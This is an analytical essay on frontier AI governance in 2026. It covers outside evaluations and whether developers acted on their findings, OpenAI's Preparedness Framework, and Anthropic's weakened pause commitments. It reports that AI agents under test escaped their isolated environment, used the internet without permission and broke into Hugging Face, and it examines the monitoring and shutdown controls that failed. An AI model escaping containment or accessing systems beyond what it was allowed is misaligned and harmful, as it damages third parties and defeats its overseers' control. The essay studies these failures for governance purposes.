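Since then, developers have generally described outside testing as a way of checking their own claims. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the purpose of outside testing as confirming evaluations or claims about safety, and recommends it "where appropriate". OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) likewise describes such tests as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. Under this brief, the testers' job ends when they deliver the report.

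*Audit Cards* (2025) takes the more demanding view that audits work only if they are technically rigorous and companies use the results in their decisions. If that is right, how a company responds to a finding is a core part of outside testing, and much of the 2023 advice left it out.

### What companies did with the findings

Outside testing happens, but less than its popularity in 2023 would suggest. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Developers ran 68% of these evaluations themselves. Some outside evaluators received funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

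The best evidence on the next steps comes from Casper, Singh and colleagues (2026), in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classified 211 of these as adverse empirical findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of those, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

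Casper and colleagues found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). To count, a response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the mitigation publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding.

This method cannot detect private fixes, just as the scoring of the White House commitments could not detect undisclosed practices. A company that read a report and fixed its model without saying so scores the same as one that ignored the report, and so does a company that announced the fix without mentioning the testers. If companies had privately addressed half of the 154 findings, the share without any response would be 43% instead of 86%. Some findings may also have concerned models that the company was about to replace anyway. The method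 could also err in the other direction if companies credited outsiders for changes they were already making.

The evidence shows that testers looked for dangers and found them. In most cases it is unknown whether companies responded, and nobody has measured whether the documented responses made the models safer. Casper and colleagues conclude only that there is limited public evidence of developers consistently responding in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify. Their sample is also broader than the 2023 advice, in which the White House asked for pre-release tests. It includes university papers about models already on sale, which companies may feel less obliged to answer.

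The study also found that policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action. This matters for the theory that voluntary practice leads to regulation, because testers had given governments evidence about specific models and governments had almost never used it to require anything.

### An incomplete recommendation, or a complete one without its last step

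If many of the 154 findings really did go unanswered, one reading is that the recommendation was incomplete. Its supporters assumed that once outsiders had shown a model to be dangerous, embarrassment or conscience would make the company act. A company that signed the White House commitments, invited testers in and then released the model unchanged had kept its promise on testing. Nobody had asked it to take the expensive step of acting on the findings, so this would be a theory failure.

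The other reading is that the advice was complete, but companies adopted only the part that produced reports and left out the part that could delay a product. That would be an implementation failure. METR had paired testing with a response. The experts in the 2023 survey rated a statement about pausing as well as the one about audits, and nobody suggested that companies should choose between them.

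The first reading fits the White House commitments better, because their text contained no duty to respond, while the second fits METR's proposal. The survey falls between them, since a company could cite the near-unanimous expert support for audits without adopting any of the other 49 statements. Anyone who recommends testing and wants it to change decisions should probably put the test and the response in the same sentence.

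Some critics would reject both readings. The forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that the theory of change behind evaluations is broken. It also argues that evaluations do harm by moving the burden of proof away from AI companies, even though experts' wide disagreement about extinction risk calls for caution. A duty to respond to findings would not fully answer this objection, because a company could still release any model in which testers found nothing. Data on findings can't settle the matter either, because they leave out the dangers that testers missed.

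Casper and colleagues compared outside evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. These mechanisms would supply the missing step and a way to check it. They would also make the next failure easier to diagnose, because an evaluator would know whether a company had fixed the problem.

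### Whether OpenAI's policy covered its own tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To prevent this, OpenAI's policy had to cover the tests, the company had to put the required safeguards in place, staff had to notice trouble, and someone had to stop the run in time.

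OpenAI's frontier safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs security controls during development and further safeguards before deployment. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

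The framework applies mainly to deployments, which include "significant agents deployed only internally". It can also apply to a model still in development if OpenAI's forecasts suggest it might pose a severe risk before release. A test run may not count as a deployment, and an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides ambiguous cases. At the High level for cybersecurity, the framework calls for safeguards against a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) only for "large-scale internal deployment".

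The policy partly covered tests. Its security controls for High models include isolating workloads and keeping incident responders on call around the clock. A model that can break into a company on its own fits the framework's description of High fairly well, so these controls should have applied to the agents in July.

The Critical level is more debatable. OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that it was and said that Astra was the first model the company had placed at that level. By the company's own ratings, the duty to halt development did not apply in July. But Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026) reports that safety experts had already argued the break-in itself showed Critical capability. The framework also requires extra safeguards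 for models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical, so a better forecast could have triggered them sooner.

Any if-then commitment has a similar problem with timing. A developer must test a model to learn whether it needs strong safeguards, and the test itself may be dangerous. The framework calls for testing a version of the model that rarely refuses requests on safety grounds, so that testers see its full ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026) confirms that the models in the July tests were running with reduced safeguards for this reason. This is a sensible way to measure danger, but it means that the model runs in its least restrained form before anyone has decided how strong its safeguards should be.

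The framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The break-in at Hugging Face was nowhere near that, so OpenAI can fairly say that the harm the framework was written to prevent did not occur. But the company lost control of a model it was testing, which is less reassuring because it would need the same controls for a more dangerous one.

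### What OpenAI's staff knew

The New York Times reported on 29 September that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduced the opening of the Times report. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) traced internal security concerns to before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022.

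The tests themselves also produced warning signs. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the probing began as early as May. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, summarised the technical report that OpenAI published in August. Around the end of May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

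OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also acknowledges that the company had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest.

Each of these facts points to a gap in OpenAI's policy, a lapse in following it, or some of both.

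| Fact | Gap or lapse? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The policy did not clearly cover test runs | Gap | It was written around deployments, and a committee decided unclear cases |
| Monitoring left out some runs with tools | Mostly gap | The policy asked for oversight of large-scale internal deployment, not of every test |
| Executives turned down the employees' warning | Either | The policy promised to investigate reports of noncompliance, but also gave leadership the final say |
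| Staff saw unauthorised internet use and the tests went on | Probably lapse | The controls for High models call for a rapid response to security incidents |
| On-call staff let the evaluation continue on 27 June | Some of both | They responded to the alert, as the policy required, but no published rule said when to stop |
| OpenAI rated Astra as Critical only after the incident | Either | The policy allowed for forecasts but left much to the committee's judgement |

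The third row is the hardest to classify. Under the framework, any employee can raise concerns about a violation or about how the company is carrying out the policy, and OpenAI promises to track and investigate them. If the two emails counted as such a report, ignoring them was a lapse. But the framework also makes the chief executive or an appointee responsible for final decisions, and that person can decide without the Safety Advisory Group. Executives who heard the warning and chose speed may therefore have acted within their own rules, which would mean that a warning could not stop anything under the policy.

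The on-call staff did not know in June which alert would matter, and a monitoring system that covers thousands of test runs probably produces many false alarms. Judging their decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts they had received and how many had turned out to be harmless. Their decision looks worse if they had heard about the earlier report of unauthorised internet use.

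The first failure therefore seems to be a gap in OpenAI's policy, which did not clearly require the company to contain and monitor a dangerous test as carefully as a deployment. The later lapses removed chances to catch the problem in time.

Much of the 2023 advice had the same gap. The White House commitments were about testing models before release. METR's proposal dealt mainly with misuse and theft of the weights, and was less specific about making the tests themselves safe. On this point, the incident is evidence against the advice as well as against OpenAI. But OpenAI's published policy on 27 June contained no firm duty to respond, so the incident is not evidence against testing followed by such a duty.

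### California's allegations and OpenAI's answer

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit mainly alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that its promises about safety and security were deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

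The two allegations correspond roughly to a gap and a lapse. If OpenAI's framework was too weak, the company could have followed it fully and still endangered the public. To show that its promises were deceptive, the state will presumably have to show that the company's actions differed from what it said. The employees' emails could support both allegations, since they suggest that executives knew about the weak monitoring and continued anyway. No court has ruled on either allegation yet.

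An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals.

The first part of that answer has some support. In the weeks after the incident, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Similar accidents at several developers suggest a shared gap in how the industry thought about testing, not just carelessness at one company. But these incidents are not fully independent evidence, because developers copy one another's methods. The answer also doesn't address the warnings specific to OpenAI, namely the emails and the alert of 27 June.

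### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI made many changes after the incident, most of which extended its rules to activities they had not clearly covered. In August it announced stronger isolation for test environments. It also made monitoring compulsory for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward) in which models at or above a certain capability use tools. If the monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under that rule, the on-call staff would have had to justify letting the June evaluation continue, rather than having to justify stopping it as they did at the time.

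The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. These pauses show that a developer will sometimes stop when its safeguards fall behind, at least briefly and after a public accident. They are weaker evidence about whether a written promise would make a developer stop before an accident.

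OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), published in September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, which are comprehensive arguments from evidence about a system's risk, as an aspiration for now. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) followed in November and set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Frontier training now takes place without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported that OpenAI can also cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

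These changes fit the view that the rules had a gap, since a company that had only failed to follow good rules would have less need for new ones. They are only moderate evidence, because a company in OpenAI's position may also find it easier to announce new rules than to admit breaking the old ones. But OpenAI said in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", which amounts to accepting that the framework was incomplete.

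The burden of the new rules may help explain the gap. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models do, and it said that the new security standards had seriously delayed its research. Executives in a hurry to release a model had a strong reason not to take such steps voluntarily, so the 2023 advice needed to spell out steps like these.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced that four organisations, including METR, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI also published protocols for handling disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a voluntary pact that six companies signed at the White House in September, which also includes independent audits.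 Both arrangements should produce more findings, but they will avoid the weakness of earlier outside testing only if a bad finding obliges the company to act.

Some of the uncertain entries in the table could still be resolved. The framework commits OpenAI to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and tracking reports of noncompliance, so OpenAI's records should show whether anyone asked the group to rule on the July tests and whether anyone treated the two emails as a formal report. The California lawsuit may make those records public.

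## When the design of the advice makes dilution likely: Anthropic's 2026 revision

Much of the 2023 advice on outside testing left out the expensive step. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy included that step as a promise to pause if safeguards fell behind, but the company removed the promise in February 2026. By the definitions used so far, the removal is diluted adoption and therefore an implementation failure. But the design of the advice may be partly at fault if people could have predicted in 2023 that a company in a race would drop the promise before having to keep it.

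If refusals never counted against advice, recommenders could ask for things that no adopter will do and always say that nobody had tried their advice. But if every refusal counted, adopters could discredit any measure they disliked by not carrying it out.

### Adoptability as part of the theory

The classic argument for blaming the design comes from *Implementation* (1973), political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's study of a federal jobs program in Oakland, California. In 1966 the Economic Development Administration promised about $23 million for public works that it expected to create about 3,000 jobs. Three years later it had spent about $3 million and created few jobs. Almost everyone involved supported the aim, but the program needed the consent of many agencies, firms and officials, who had other priorities, different deadlines or objections to the details.

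Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 decision points and, because several parties had to agree at many of them, 70 separate agreements. If each agreement is reached independently with probability p, the chance of getting all 70 is p⁷⁰. That chance is about one in six million when p is 80%, under 3% when p is 95%, and only about 49% even when p is 99%.

These figures are too pessimistic as forecasts because people who fail to agree can try again, as Elinor Bowen pointed out in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox* (1982). If the parties get three independent attempts at each agreement, with an 80% chance each time, they reach it 99.2% of the time, and the chance of reaching all 70 rises to about 57%. Every extra consent still makes a plan more fragile, so whoever designs it should count the consents beforehand.

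An effective pause needs fewer agreements than Oakland's public works, but they are harder to get. Suppose five leading developers must each keep a promise to pause through four generations of models, which makes 20 decisions. If each decision has a 90% chance of going the right way, given that all earlier ones did, the chance that all 20 do is about 12%. Second attempts help less here, since a developer that has already trained a dangerous model can't go back and pause before training it. Once one developer refuses to pause, the others also have less reason to do so. A law could replace most of the 20 voluntary decisions, which is one reason supporters of scaling policies wanted regulation to follow.

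Pressman and Wildavsky also criticised the agency in Oakland for helping employers pay for buildings and equipment in return for promises to hire, when it could have subsidised the wages of workers they actually hired. Scaling policies have a similar weakness. A developer gets credit as soon as it publishes a promise to pause, but the time to keep that promise comes years later, when nobody can make it do so.

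Still, surgeons who refuse to wash their hands don't show that handwashing is bad advice. A refusal should count against a recommendation only if the recommender could have predicted it and could have proposed a more acceptable alternative that would have done more good. Suppose a strict measure would prevent 100 incidents but has a 10% chance of lasting adoption, while a milder one would prevent 30 and has a 60% chance. If a rejected measure prevents nothing, the strict measure prevents 10 incidents on average and the milder one 18. But if adopters who reject the strict measure still keep enough of it to prevent 15 incidents, and those who reject the milder one keep enough to prevent five, the averages become 23.5 and 20. A theory of change should therefore include estimates of what adopters will do when compliance becomes burdensome and how much of the measure they will keep if they refuse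 to comply fully.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version before the rewrite. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and the company has amended it four times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, was still current on 2 December.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards that fall behind | No training or deployment of models that could cause catastrophe, with an exception if rivals lacked equivalent safeguards | Delay in two situations that depend on rivals; otherwise Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" |
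| Protecting model weights from states | Widely understood as a requirement for the next levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Models that can do an entry-level researcher's job | A written case that the company has dealt with the risks of misalignment | No threshold at this level |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some internal models |
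| Future safeguards | Higher safety levels, mostly undefined | A public Roadmap of non-binding goals |

Williams and Freund point out in their analysis for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. For future safeguards, the company used to start from a high standard and could lower it if rivals did not match it. It now starts from a lower one and will raise it if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

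Anthropic still promises to delay in only two narrow situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that can dramatically accelerate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. This promise lasts only as long as the lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic must match them. Neither situation covers a close race with a competitor that can't make such a case.

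The later amendments did not restore the old promise. Version 3.1 stated explicitly that the company could pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a public report, but guaranteed the fully unredacted version only to at least 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance had received it.

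The new policy is much weaker than Anthropic's own version 1.0 from 2023, with its narrow emergency exception. The gap is smaller with METR's 2023 proposal, which let a developer keep scaling if it admitted the danger. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must acknowledge in its Risk Reports when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must approve the report. But the policy is still weaker than METR's proposal, which made pausing the default and continuing a last resort, because Anthropic now continues by default and has to describe its efforts to get regulation.

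### Anthropic's assessment of its own theory

When Anthropic published version 3.0, it listed which parts of its original theory had worked and which had not. Its explanations partly concern outside conditions, which neither the recommender nor the adopter controlled. Such conditions do not always excuse the theory. If it predicted that governments would act and they did not, the prediction was wrong, even though the company could not make them act.

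Anthropic counts as a success the protections it activated in May 2025 under ASL-3, the third of its safety levels. They include classifiers, separate models that block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. According to Karnofsky, the policy helped because a public goal backed by the company's leaders gave everyone involved a reason to cooperate. Engineers had to build the classifiers into live products, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners selling the models had to run the same filters. This is an insider's account, but it is evidence about how the policy worked as well as about the result, and it fits the forcing-function theory.

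The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in execution that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The filters did not run on contractors' conversations for the first eleven months. Contractors are probably less dangerous than the general public, but this was still a failure of coverage. In the same month that it activated the safeguards, Anthropic also narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, arguing that the threats in question did not warrant protection against such insiders. That may be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet.

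An earlier review shows how lapses can turn into lower requirements. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had left basic techniques out of some tests, and had not designed the tests in one domain to leave the promised sixfold safety margin. It judged the added risk minimal. Its new policy allowed six months between rounds instead of three and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic said, plausibly, that rushing made the tests worse and that the science could not support a precise margin.

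OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months, and eleven companies had followed Anthropic by the time Williams and Freund wrote. This supports the prediction that others would adopt such policies. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic's example caused them to, since METR and the British government were asking for the same thing. Several companies have since weakened their promises, so imitation can also lower standards.

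Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

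This looks like a theory failure. The testing had lapses, but better execution would not have removed the ambiguity. METR's plan depended on accurate tests, and METR recommended it before anyone knew whether such tests could exist. That weakens the objection Anthropic could make, that the immature science of evaluation was an outside condition.

The ambiguity hurt some parts of the theory much more than others. It weakened the public case for action, because uncertain results do not alarm people, but it did not stop Anthropic from adding safeguards as a precaution. It need not have stopped a pause either, because a policy can require the developer to show that a model is safe and treat doubtful cases as dangerous. Since 2024, Anthropic had required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Ambiguous tests are therefore a poor explanation for dropping the pause,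 although they explain the lack of agreement about risk well.

**Governments.** Anthropic blamed slow government action on a shift towards competitiveness and economic growth. That shift was mostly an outside condition. Still, supporters of scaling policies had expected governments to build on them, so the theory's forecast was at least too optimistic about how soon and how strongly governments would act. Anthropic may also be partly responsible. Williams and Freund argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation, and that Anthropic's efforts seemed to fall short of what its own argument called for.

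Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the strongest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". It could have redefined its higher safety levels to make them easy to meet, but said this would go against the spirit of the policy. A requirement that no company can meet without stopping work is a design weakness unless stopping is the intended result.

| Part of the theory | Result | Diagnosis |
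| --- | --- | --- |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Better protection, with gaps in coverage | Theory supported; the gaps are implementation failures |
| Similar policies elsewhere | Wide adoption, followed by some weakening | Theory partly supported |
| Agreement about danger | Tests too ambiguous to persuade others | Theory failure |
| Help from governments | Slower and weaker than hoped | Outside conditions, but also a failed forecast |
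| Security against states | Out of reach without a pause or something close to it | Theory failure, if the aim was to keep scaling |

The last diagnosis depends on which theory one accepts. Under the brake theory, a requirement that forces a company to stop has worked, so removing it is an implementation failure. Under the forcing-function theory, such a requirement was a badly chosen target.

### Karnofsky's case against the old design

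Karnofsky has defended the forcing-function theory but admitted mistakes in applying it. He and METR had based their targets on what would make the risk low, and assumed that companies would push back if a target was unrealistic. He had not expected people to treat the policies as hard promises that were very difficult to revise.

The results at Anthropic varied with the difficulty of the target. Resistance to jailbreaks was an ambitious goal that turned out to be achievable, and many departments worked on it urgently. The goals for the next level were so daunting and abstract that the urgency disappeared. Staff could attempt projects that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. Karnofsky compared this to running, where trying to beat your own record gets you a better time than trying to beat the world record.

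Strict targets may also have drawn effort away from better uses. Karnofsky worried that the focus on protecting model weights had led the company to neglect many small, dull improvements that would have made it more secure overall.

Karnofsky's most important objection to the old policy was about honesty. The policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down drastically if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. This put enormous pressure on staff to find that models were below the thresholds, or that safeguards were on track. Karnofsky did not think the company had made unreasonable calls, but Karnofsky had felt the pressure. If Karnofsky is right, a stricter promise can make the tests it depends on less reliable.

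So far the Roadmap has produced some of what Karnofsky predicted. One goal was for an internal method to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was not trivial, since Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of success when it set it. But Anthropic both chose the goal and graded the result. The result is evidence that achievable goals get done, but it doesn't show that they reduce risk more than the old goals would have.

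### An early test: the research threshold

The claim about honesty also got a test in 2026. Version 3.4 has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if, among other things, it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI. Crossing the threshold no longer requires a pause, so if the pause was the main source of pressure, Anthropic should now find it easier to be frank.

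The first reports under the new policy were only partly reassuring. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. In the public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic was less certain, giving a central estimate of just under two and calling a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

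METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the project, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), arguing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it.

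On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest released model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covered only that model, while the statement to investors was about where the company's research was going.

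This declaration somewhat supports Karnofsky. Under the old policy, admitting to something like this would have committed the company to a pause or to using its exit clause, so it might have waited longer to do so. But Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it legal reasons not to mislead buyers, and METR had published its findings five days earlier. The August report also suggests that the pause was not the only source of pressure. A company can want to look safe, or to avoid alarming customers, even if its policy doesn't require a pause.

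Outside review may be a better remedy. Williams and Freund had objected that Anthropic would largely be "grading its own homework", since version 3.0 required independent review only in rare cases. In practice, Anthropic allowed more outside review than it had to. It gave METR extensive access to private data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but that it made no redactions. The Trust could have requested a review of the August report too, but Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not.

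### The case against the adopter

The critics reply that Anthropic removed the core component just as it was about to matter, and the dates are consistent with this. On 10 February 2026 the company announced that its latest model did not reach the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job, but that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Crossing that threshold would have required a written case about the risks of misalignment. Two weeks later version 3.0 removed it. By November the company had declared that it had met the new threshold. Version 3.0 had based the new threshold on the higher of the two old research thresholds, and later versions redefined it.

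Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, so one model's test results can't have been the original reason. But he also reported that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within about two years, and Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels. Both sides therefore agree that the company acted because the promise was likely to constrain it, but they disagree about whether that was a good reason.

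Karnofsky answered that waiting would have been worse. If the company had kept the promise until the last moment and then used its exit clause, he argued, others would have learned that such commitments last only until they become inconvenient. He may be right, but critics can say that others learned much the same lesson in February. The promise also gave the company an incentive before it came due. Karnofsky conceded that embarrassment and bad performance reviews are a weaker incentive than the prospect of having to stop training models, although more realistic goals might make up for it.

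The critics also dispute that politics was an outside condition. One commenter on Karnofsky's explanation had expected the broken commitments and was more saddened by what seemed to be an attempt to avoid responsibility for the lack of regulation. Lawmakers rely heavily on developers for information about what is feasible, and Karnofsky similarly observed that governments find it much easier to require things companies already do. So when the best-known supporter of a conditional pause gives it up as unrealistic, a law requiring one becomes harder to pass.

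Karnofsky thought the effect could go either way, because regulators might also conclude that they can't leave safety to companies. No one has measured either effect. But political will was less fixed than the February announcement implied. By September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and hundreds of AI employees had called for a slower pace, the White House had secured new commitments from the industry. Anthropic's own lobbying is also in dispute. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked draft bill from the company was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

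Under the test proposed earlier, a refusal counts against the advice if it was predictable and a better alternative was available. The refusal was predictable, and METR included an exit in its proposal because it predicted the problem. The unrealistic part was the nearly unconditional promise that Anthropic chose to make in 2023. Most of the fault for that promise lies with Anthropic, which designed it. METR bears a small share for relying on clear tests and for targets that it and Karnofsky had not checked for feasibility.

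Anthropic also had alternatives to dropping the promise. It could have kept the pause as the default but allowed broader exceptions, with a public declaration each time it used one. Karnofsky objected that the evidence was so ambiguous that the declaration would have alarmed hardly anyone. Williams and Freund suggested less demanding commitments that wouldn't depend on rivals' behaviour, such as minimum spending on the safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Anthropic could have added these without risking its position in the race, so the collective action problem doesn't explain their absence.

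### Whose predictions aged better

Supporters and critics of scaling policies also argued in 2026 about whose views from 2023 had held up better. The critics, who had doubted Anthropic would keep its promise, were closer to right about that, but the supporters were closer to right about adoption. Other companies wrote similar policies, and at least one developer built stronger safeguards because of its own policy. Hubinger had hoped that governments would turn the policies into hard rules, which has only partly happened. Some laws now require developers to have a framework, but Karnofsky did not think any had come close to requiring a pause.

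Christiano's main worry, that developers might not adopt good policies or carry them out, may have aged best.

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to the revision, mainly because a company without a pause commitment is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and they preferred honesty about the company's limits to a promise it would not keep. They left open whether the change would do good overall, since that depended on how Anthropic carried it out and whether others used it as an excuse.

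Their argument is strongest if the old promise had little effect on behaviour. It is weaker if staff felt pressure from the promise, as Karnofsky reported, because a promise that nobody expected the company to keep would not have distorted anyone's judgement.

### The November statement and the release pause

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning of the dangers. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Center's charges included dropping pause commitments and lobbying to weaken safety bills. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to the Center's newsletter *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

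The charge about the pause is accurate, but the signatories also wrote that Anthropic had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Quietly" is a poor description of the February revision, which the company announced publicly and Karnofsky defended at length. It fits some of the earlier changes better, such as the narrower security standard of May 2025, although Anthropic listed those in its changelog.

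The signatures are weak evidence about whether the theory or the company was at fault. The signatories include both campaigners for a pause in AI development and accelerationists who want to build AI as fast as possible, and these groups can't have the same complaint about a missing pause. Two leaders of the Future of Life Institute also signed. Their institute's index had given Anthropic the best grade of any company, but that grade was a C+, so signing was consistent with it.

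Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief executive discussed some of the same issues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei (2026) admitted to many mistakes but thought the company's record justified its strategy of leading the field and pulling others towards better practices. Amodei still considered a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI improving itself. The essay also described first steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily, including pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

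Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic halted general releases. Karnofsky's supporters can argue that a company does not need a binding promise to hold back when circumstances call for it. Critics can answer that a pause was feasible, so the old promise was more realistic than Anthropic had claimed. Neither argument is conclusive, because halting general releases is a much smaller sacrifice than halting training. It also does little about the danger the research threshold is meant to address, which comes mainly from models that a company uses internally. A stronger test would be whether Anthropic delays training or internal use of a model while a close rival carries on.

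## Whether a weak version blocks or prepares a stronger one

When Anthropic held back general releases in November 2026, Amodei also proposed a law to slow the whole industry. The voluntary step could make such a law easier to pass, since lawmakers can see that a company has managed it, but it could also persuade them that they can wait to pass it.

The credit a diluted measure deserves therefore depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose a voluntary testing pledge prevents ten serious incidents a year compared with having no rule. If the pledge blocked a law that would have prevented 100, the result is 90 more incidents a year.

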